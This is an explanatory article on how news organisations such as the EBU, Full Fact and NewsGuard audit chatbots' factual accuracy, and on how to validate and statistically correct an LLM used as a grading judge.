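Chance can explain only part of this. There were 23 sets of about 120 answers each, because Yle graded one set in Finnish and one in Swedish. If the true rate were 45% everywhere, the lowest and highest rates among the 23 sets would typically be around 36% and 54%.

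Grades may differ between broadcasters because the chatbots are worse in some languages or work less well with some broadcasters' websites. Some newsrooms may also have graded more strictly than others, and the EBU acknowledges that this probably contributed. It warns that the study wasn't designed to compare countries or languages. Each broadcaster graded only its own set of answers, so it's impossible to tell from the data whether low grades came from strict grading or bad answers.

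Having newsrooms grade some of each other's answers would have helped. Fourteen of the 23 sets shared a language with at least one other, including four in English and three each in French and German, so those newsrooms could have done this without translation.

Answers in English were more likely to include a direct link. This difference can't come from the raters, because the researchers measured it by searching the text for "http".

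The BBC also compared its results with those from its earlier round, which used answers from December 2024. The share with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, and the share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%. The drop in accuracy issues could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about 1 percentage point to a fall of about 13. The later questions may also have been easier, because the organizers had to choose them further in advance and could include fewer fast-moving stories.

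The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, which accompanied the results, describes a good answer to a news question and classifies the errors the journalists found. The classification helps in writing level descriptions because it provides real examples for raters to practice on.

### The same question every day

A chatbot can answer a question wrongly one day and correctly the next, and an audit that asks each question only once can't detect this. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, designed its benchmark to find such changes. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

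Fact-checkers annotated the answers by hand, with benchmark answers that they had prepared. They used five criteria:

- **Factuality:** are the claims accurate, and do they represent the evidence correctly?
- **Transparency:** does the chatbot cite good sources, admit uncertainty and separate fact from opinion?
- **Timeliness:** is the information current, and does the chatbot recognize when it may not be?
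- **Consistency:** does the chatbot give essentially the same answer on different days and to different wordings?
- **Civic responsibility:** is the answer balanced on questions that matter to democracy, and does it avoid spreading misinformation?

Factuality is closest to factual reliability, but it overlaps with timeliness. An outdated benefit rate that a chatbot presents as current is both false and stale, so a single error can count against the chatbot twice. Consistency applies to a series of answers, and a chatbot that is wrong in the same way every day would score well on it.

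Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some chatbots presented old information as current or didn't account for a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact describes this as leaving out caveats, but on the illustrative scale it counts as a false claim, because the wording covers places where the rule doesn't apply. Clear failures of consistency were rare, though in one case a chatbot stopped answering coherently.

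Repeating a test daily shows how much a single result depends on luck. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in seven, a test on a random day has an 86% chance of missing the problem, while ten weeks of daily testing would find about ten wrong answers. The error rate from repeated tests also better describes the risk to users, who mostly ask once.

However, asking each question repeatedly can't make up for having few questions. Suppose a chatbot gets the same 80% of questions right every time. With 22 questions, the 95% margin of error for its success rate on similar questions is about 17 percentage points, whether it answers each question once or 70 times.

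It is also hard to tell why an answer changed. The company may have updated the model, the chatbot may have found different web pages, or the wording may vary at random. The grade can also change because the annotator was stricter on Monday than on Sunday. Regrading some of Sunday's stored answers along with Monday's would test for this. Full Fact published its questions, benchmark answers and analysis, so outsiders can at least check the standard that the annotators applied. It plans more reports over the following year.

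### Testing chatbots with known falsehoods

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots with false claims that are already spreading. In August 2026, it and the US public broadcaster NPR tested 30 false narratives on six chatbots and four search engines. For search engines, the auditors have to decide whether a grade covers the AI summary, the links below it or both.

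NewsGuard's regular audit uses 10 false claims. Its analysts first establish that each one is false, using primary documents, public data and experts, as NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints Process* explains. They then ask each chatbot about it in three ways: as a neutral user, as someone who assumes the claim is true, and as someone who wants to spread it. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* sets out three grades for the answers:

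- **Debunk:** the chatbot refutes the claim or identifies it as misinformation.
- **Non-response:** it neither recognizes nor refutes the claim, and says something like "I cannot provide an answer".
- **Misinformation:** it repeats the claim, with or without a warning to be cautious.

A chatbot can earn the top grade, "debunk", by refuting the claim even if it gets another fact wrong. Raters only need to judge how the chatbot handled one claim they already know is false, so they would probably agree more often than journalists who have to check a whole answer, but NewsGuard's description of its scoring gives no agreement figure.

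The way non-responses are graded has changed. Axios reported that in an earlier audit of Russian disinformation, avoiding the question counted as "No Misinformation", as debunking did. By June 2025, avoiding the question counted as a failure. In that month's *AI False Claims Monitor*, Talbot and Olson (2025) graded 330 answers from 11 chatbots and found 198 debunks, 38 non-responses and 94 answers with false information. They reported a "fail rate" of 40%, which would have been 28% under the earlier rule.

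Whether chatbots improved or got worse in NewsGuard's tests depends on whether non-responses count as failures. NewsGuard (2025) announced that the average fail rate had doubled in a year, because chatbots had repeated false claims in 35% of answers, up from 18%. Over the same year, non-responses fell from 31% to 0%, according to NewsGuard figures that the EBU quotes. If non-responses count as failures, the fail rate fell from 49% to 35%.

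| What counts as a failure | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the claim, as a share of all responses | 18% | 35% |
| Repeating the claim or not responding | 49% | 35% |
| Repeating the claim, as a share of responses other than non-responses | 26% | 35% |

The fail rate went down under the definition Talbot and Olson had used. Chatbots had stopped declining to answer, so they both repeated and debunked more false claims. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

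NewsGuard's January 2026 audit, the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), found that chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time, down from 35%. The fall isn't clear evidence of progress, because each audit uses a different set of ten claims. Replacing one claim that no chatbot repeats with one that they all repeat would raise the rate by 10 points.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that repeating an audit weeks later will probably produce different answers, because new reporting appears and companies update their models. So a later audit can't confirm the original grades, and checking them would require regrading the stored answers.

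### Why the failure rates aren't comparable

The table compares how the three organizations test chatbots, using NewsGuard's regular audit.

| | EBU and BBC | Full Fact | NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 on the news, from real searches | 22, from simple facts to contested civic topics | 10 false claims, each asked in three ways |
| Standard of truth | The facts on the day of the answer, as the journalist finds them | Prepared benchmark answers | Claims already shown to be false |
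| Repetition | One answer per chatbot and question in each of 23 sets | Daily for ten weeks | One answer to each prompt |

The choice of questions alone can greatly change the result. In the EBU study, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers to a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Full Fact's results also seem to vary with the task. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions a trial earlier in 2026 in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when they assessed false claims.

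The same answer can pass one audit and fail another. NewsGuard's June 2025 test included the false claim that flight data showed a Chinese military cargo plane flying to Iran. Suppose a chatbot replies, without links, that this is false and that the flights belonged to Cargolux, "a Belgian airline". Cargolux is actually from Luxembourg. NewsGuard would record a debunk, its best grade. Under the EBU's rules, the answer would have a minor accuracy issue and a significant sourcing issue, so it would count toward the 45%. On the illustrative scale, it would get a 3.

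If the chatbot instead declined to answer, NewsGuard would record a non-response, the EBU would leave it out of the percentages, and it would get an N on the illustrative scale. The EBU's 20% and NewsGuard's 35% therefore don't show that one group of chatbots was more accurate than the other. For a fair comparison, raters from each organization would need to grade the same few hundred stored answers under every set of rules, with at least two raters per answer.

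## Can a language model apply the scale in place of people?

Journalists would need a long time to grade the same few hundred answers under several audits' rules. A language model could do it much faster and more cheaply. Researchers call a model used this way a judge, and its grades need validation just as people's do.

### What the judge needs

For the illustrative scale, the judge's prompt should contain the question, the answer and its date, the evidence for checking the claims, and the rule for each level with a few borderline examples. It should also include an instruction to check the direct answer first. The judge should then return the claim that decided the grade, a quotation from the evidence and the grade, or report that the evidence is inconclusive.

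Without evidence, a judge can use only what it learned in training. A judge whose training ended in 2023 could easily accept Copilot's figure of 30 NATO members.

Jing, Billa and Godbout (2025), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, built a judge for faithfulness, using travel data from Expedia. The prompt contained a source text, a text that a model had generated from it, and these rules (shortened):

| Grade | Rule |
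|---|---|
| 5 | The source supports everything |
| 4 | One minor item lacks support |
| 3 | Several items lack support, but none would harm the reader's experience |
| 2 | One or more items are inaccurate, and some or all would harm the reader's experience |
| 1 | Most or all of the text is inaccurate and would harm the reader's experience |

The judge had to explain its reasoning before giving the grade. To test the judge, Jing and colleagues took 51 five-sentence summaries and had GPT-4o insert errors in them by changing a fact or adding one that wasn't in the source. The table shows the average grades.

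| Judge | No errors | A changed fact in every sentence | An added fact in every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.90 | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| GPT-4, no reasoning | 4.84 | 1.57 | 2.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.62 | 1.07 | 1.96 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, no reasoning | 4.61 | 3.67 | 3.82 |

GPT-4 followed the scale well, and changing a single sentence lowered its average grade to 3.23. Claude 3 Haiku gave high grades to summaries in which every sentence was wrong, and asking for its reasoning made this worse. These models are obsolete, but their different results under the same rules are a good reason to test each judge separately.

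Even GPT-4 missed some plain contradictions. It gave a 5 to a sentence saying that a pending card charge would not be dropped automatically, although according to the source it "will be dropped automatically".

The study shows that some judges' grades fall as planted errors accumulate, but it didn't compare them with grades given by people. It also measured faithfulness rather than truth.

### Comparing the judge with people

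The usual way to validate a judge is to compare its grades with people's on held-out answers, which nobody used while writing the prompt. A developer who revises the prompt until the judge matches a set of human grades can't use the same set to show that the judge works. The result also needs a human baseline, because a kappa of 0.5 between judge and person is poor if two people reach 0.9, but about as good as can be expected if they reach 0.5.

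In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's judgments with those of experts. They studied what chatbots do when a user disputes an answer, for example by calling it "completely false". Llama 3.3 70B judged whether the chatbot then kept its claim, softened it, dropped it or replaced it, but not whether the claim was true. Agreement (kappa) was 0.52 between the model and an expert on 320 responses, and 0.54 between two experts on 100 of them.

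The judge may not be as consistent as a second expert, although the two kappas make it look that way. The two experts agreed on 69 of the 100 responses, and the judge matched them on only 31 of those 69 (45%). Even if it had matched the first expert on all the rest of the 100, it would have agreed with that expert on only 62, compared with 71% of the full 320. The 100 responses were therefore harder for the judge than the others, so the two kappas aren't directly comparable. A fairer test would calculate both on the same responses.

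Much of the difficulty was in distinguishing kept claims from softened ones. When Alnasser and colleagues merged the four categories into "kept or softened" and "dropped or replaced", both kappas rose to 0.67, and the judge matched the experts' shared label 85% of the time. This is decent evidence that the judge can detect whether a chatbot gave up a claim, but not that it can measure how much the chatbot changed it.

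A judge can miss errors even when its overall agreement is high, just as people can. The developer therefore needs a table comparing the judge's grades with the final human grades, with enough answers at each level of the scale. Disagreements are also worth rechecking, since the new judge in the TREC study agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judges.

### High grades in the right order

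Agreement was much worse in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026). In a field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap, employees used AI to write plans for adopting AI and responses to concerns about it. GPT-4o-mini graded the documents for qualities such as insight and completeness, not for factual accuracy. Pairs of trained people also graded 61 of them.

The model gave the documents an average of 15.6 points, out of a maximum of 20 or 22, while people gave them 10.7. Agreement between the model and the people was worse than chance, with a weighted kappa of −0.40 for one set of raters and −0.21 for the other. But the model ranked the documents similarly to the people's average scores, with a rank correlation of 0.79 for the plans and 0.58 for the responses.

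The model's high grades alone can't explain the negative kappas. Suppose people give three documents 8, 10 and 12 points, and a model gives them 13, 15 and 17. The two never agree, but kappa with quadratic weights is still 0.18, because it is positive whenever the scores tend to rise and fall together. The negative values are therefore hard to reconcile with the rank correlations, and may come from the way the calculation handled the scores. The gap of nearly five points is better evidence than the kappas that the model was too lenient. The people were also a weak standard, because they agreed little with each other (weighted kappa 0.21).

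A judge can rank chatbots correctly even if many of its individual grades are wrong. Suppose it misgrades 30% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, at random. Chatbot A gives bad answers 10% of the time and chatbot B 20%. The judge will flag about 34% of A's answers as bad and 38% of B's, so with 5,000 answers from each it will almost certainly rank A first. But only about one in five of the answers it flags for A will be bad.

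A language model can replace human graders only if its mistakes don't favor one of the chatbots. In the Gap experiment, the model gave higher grades to longer plans, and the group with the better average grade wrote 740 words per plan, compared with 454 for the other group. Adjusting for length reduced the difference between the groups' average grades by about a third, from 4.96 points to 3.34. Some of the longer plans may have deserved their higher grades, so it is unclear how much length itself affected the grading. A wordy chatbot could gain an unfair advantage in the same way.

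### Can the model replace one of the raters?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test with a yes-or-no result. The test needs at least three human raters and about 50 to 100 answers.

1. Leave out one rater and use the other raters' grades as the standard.
2. For each answer, check whether the model or the left-out rater is closer to that standard. A tie counts for both.
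3. Calculate the share of answers on which the model does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model.
4. Reduce the rater's share by an allowance, because human grading costs more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
5. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the rater's reduced share.
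6. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model is closer on 10 answers out of 100, the left-out rater is closer on 15, and they tie on 75. The model is then at least as close as the rater on 85% of answers, and the rater is at least as close as the model on 90%. With the allowance for experts, the model has to beat 70%, and its 85% is significantly higher (*t* = −3.0). With the allowance for crowd workers, it has to beat 80%, and the difference isn't significant (*t* = −1.0).

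The model can therefore pass while doing slightly worse than the person it replaces. The allowance is largest for experts, who tend to grade the subjects where mistakes are most serious. This is a sensible way to weigh costs, but a developer who grades medical answers may want a smaller allowance.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. On SummEval, one of the ten, which contains ratings of summaries, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency. Consistency, which is whether the summary's facts match the source, is the closest of the four to factual reliability. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

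The test requires the same raters to grade many of the same answers, which is difficult when checking one long answer takes hours. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of answers with three human grades each, replaces one grade per answer with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha).

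Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, most of them about qualities other than factual reliability, such as irony or abuse. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). About 100 items were often enough. One dataset had independently known right answers. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

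Passing the test means less when people agree poorly with each other. The specialists who checked news claims for Wilde and colleagues had an alpha of 0.39, so a model could pass even if it lowered alpha to about 0.33. When human alpha is below 0.1, a model that answers at random can pass, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Neither test can detect a mistake that the people and the model share.

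### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Some developers check a judge by comparing it with another model, which is inexpensive but not very informative. In the Gap experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini graded 176 documents, and their grades agreed closely (ICC = 0.92). Their averages differed by only 0.34 points, so GPT-4o was probably almost as lenient as GPT-4o-mini. Similarly, the nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested agreed closely about what counts as hate speech but applied the label more readily than people did.

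Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same factual mistakes or favor the same style. A panel of model judges therefore improves accuracy only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of false claims. Both will miss the same claim only 4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they always miss the same claims, even though they will then agree perfectly on which claims are false. A developer can distinguish these cases by planting errors and counting how many both judges miss.

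### Correcting a total for known errors

If people have measured how often a judge is wrong, a developer can correct its totals. Suppose a judge flags 30% of a chatbot's answers as bad. On the human-graded sample, it caught 90% of the bad answers and cleared 80% of the good ones, so it wrongly flagged 20% of the good ones. If *b* is the true share of bad answers, then:

0.30 = 0.90*b* + 0.20(1 − *b*)

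This gives *b* = 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 answers, 143 would be bad, and the judge would flag 129 of them. It would also flag 171 of the 857 good ones, for a total of 300 flagged answers.

In general, if the judge flags a share *f* of the answers, catches a share *c* of the bad ones and clears a share *g* of the good ones, the corrected rate is:

*b* = (*f* + *g* − 1) / (*c* + *g* − 1)

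*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the uncorrected figure is too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For this judge, the figure changes from too high to too low at the point where two-thirds of the answers are bad.

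Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's own error rates. If the judge graded 1,000 answers and people had checked its grades on 100 bad and 100 good ones, the interval for the 14% would run from about 2% to 24%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the good answers, which are so numerous that a small change in the false-alarm rate matters a lot. Checking 400 good answers instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 8% to 21%. They recommend a small pilot to decide which kind of answer to check more of.

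### Correcting several levels

The same method works for a graded scale, with one equation per level. In this invented example, the scale's grades fall into three groups. Each row shows how the judge graded the answers that people had placed in one of the groups.

| Human grade | Judge: 3 or 4 | Judge: 2 | Judge: 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 0 or 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% |

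Suppose the judge then grades 1,000 new answers and puts 680 in the top group, 180 in the middle and 140 at the bottom. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the true numbers in the three groups, then:

- 0.90*x* + 0.50*y* + 0.20*z* = 680
- 0.10*x* + 0.40*y* + 0.20*z* = 180
- 0.10*y* + 0.60*z* = 140

The solution is 600, 200 and 200. The judge rated 14% of direct answers as at least partly wrong, but the corrected figure is 20%.

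With all five grades, there are five equations and 25 percentages to estimate, so people have to grade enough answers at every level. The sample can contain more than the usual share of bad answers, because each row describes only the answers with that human grade. If the judge treats two levels almost identically, the equations can't separate them reliably, and small changes in the data will cause large swings in the results or even negative numbers. In that case, it is better to merge the two levels before making the correction.

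### When the correction fails

The correction divides by *c* + *g* − 1, so it is unstable when the judge is weak. For the judge that catches 90% of bad answers and clears 80% of good ones, the divisor is 0.7, and an error of two percentage points in the share flagged changes the result by about three percentage points. For a judge that catches 60% and clears 50%, the divisor is 0.1, and the same error changes the result by 20 points.

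A worse problem is that the judge's error rates can differ between chatbots. Suppose the judge catches 90% of chatbot A's bad answers but only 60% of chatbot B's, perhaps because B's errors are harder to spot. It accepts 80% of the good answers from both. The developer measured these rates only for A but applies them to both.

| | Truly bad | Flagged | Corrected with A's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
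| Chatbot A | 20% | 34% | 20% |
| Chatbot B | 25% | 30% | 14% |

B is worse than A but appears better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data, from two models' answers to biology questions. One of the judges, Gemma 4 31B, had a *c* + *g* − 1 of 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3. In simulations with a gap of similar size, using one correction for both models gave worse comparisons than using the judge's uncorrected figures.

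Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each chatbot. Another method estimates each chatbot's share of bad answers from human grades and uses the judge only to adjust that estimate. For example, if people find that 15% of a chatbot's sampled answers are bad, and the judge flags 33% of that sample but 30% of all the chatbot's answers, the simplest version lowers the estimate by three points, to 12%. In the simulations, a refined version was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen formula when judges were weak.

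Neither method can correct for mistakes in the human grades, or show which of the flagged answers are actually bad.

### Right grades for the wrong reasons

Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that agreement with people shows only that a model is consistent with them. The model might rely on a feature of the text that usually accompanies the property being graded. A model grading factual reliability could give high grades to carefully worded answers that cite sources. If most such answers are true, it will match people's grades most of the time without checking any facts.

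Pita describes an earlier experiment in which language models classified whether one sentence followed from another. They had learned to answer yes when the sentences shared most of their words. On examples where this shortcut gave the wrong answer, they were right less than 10% of the time, compared with 97% for people. Those models were much simpler than current judges, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is now.

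People and language models can use the same shortcut. In another study that Pita cites, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged whether the daters were attracted to each other. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with one another but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both took negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations negative words weakly predicted attraction.

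Pita's proposed remedy is to split the property into yes-or-no questions, require a quotation for each answer, and combine the answers with a written rule. The illustrative scale suits this approach because its levels already depend on four such questions. The judge could answer them, and ordinary software could work out the grade. Errors would be easier to trace, but the judge could still answer a question for the wrong reason and then find a quotation to fit. Pita outlines the method without testing it, and accepts that simple properties, such as whether a text is positive or negative, don't need it.

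The opposing view is that a model's validated agreement with human graders is enough for a narrow use. Calderon and colleagues say that researchers can rely on a model's labels once it has passed their test. If a newsroom wants only the error rate of one chatbot on one kind of question, and the human-graded sample represents those answers well, it doesn't need to know how the model reached its grades. The comparison with human grades already measures how often the model is wrong.

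The reply is convincing as long as the answers stay the same. A judge that relies on citations would fail if a new chatbot added real-looking sources to false claims, and developers couldn't detect this problem from the old sample. They can find such shortcuts without seeing inside the model by giving it the same planted-error and style tests as human raters. Passing both tests is much stronger evidence for a judge than only agreeing with people on ordinary answers.

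Few researchers validate a language model's measurements thoroughly. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) identifies 27 papers in eight leading journals that used language models to measure social concepts, in 50 tasks. The papers reported no validation for eight tasks. For 28 of the other 42, they reported only one kind of evidence, usually a comparison with people's labels or another reference. One comparison used 50 of 68,000 posts.

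### When to validate the judge again

A judge consists of a model, a prompt and a source of evidence, and changing any of them can change the grades. Pita reports a case in which a model found appeals to authority in a set of texts 96% more often than people did, but 38% less often than people after worked examples were added to its prompt. The scale's range can matter too, as Li and colleagues found when they compared ranges from 0–5 to 0–100.

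The judge also needs to be validated again when it grades a new chatbot, a major update to an old one, or answers in a new subject or language. A large shift in the grades is another reason to check, since it could come from the chatbot or from the judge.

Two samples can separate these causes. The developer can keep a few hundred human-graded answers private and have the judge regrade them after every change to its model or prompt, and on a regular schedule in case the provider has updated the model without notice. Because the answers stay the same, any shift in the grades means the judge has changed. But this sample contains only old errors, so people also need to grade some answers from each new chatbot. These should be chosen without regard to the judge's grades so that they can include errors the judge missed.
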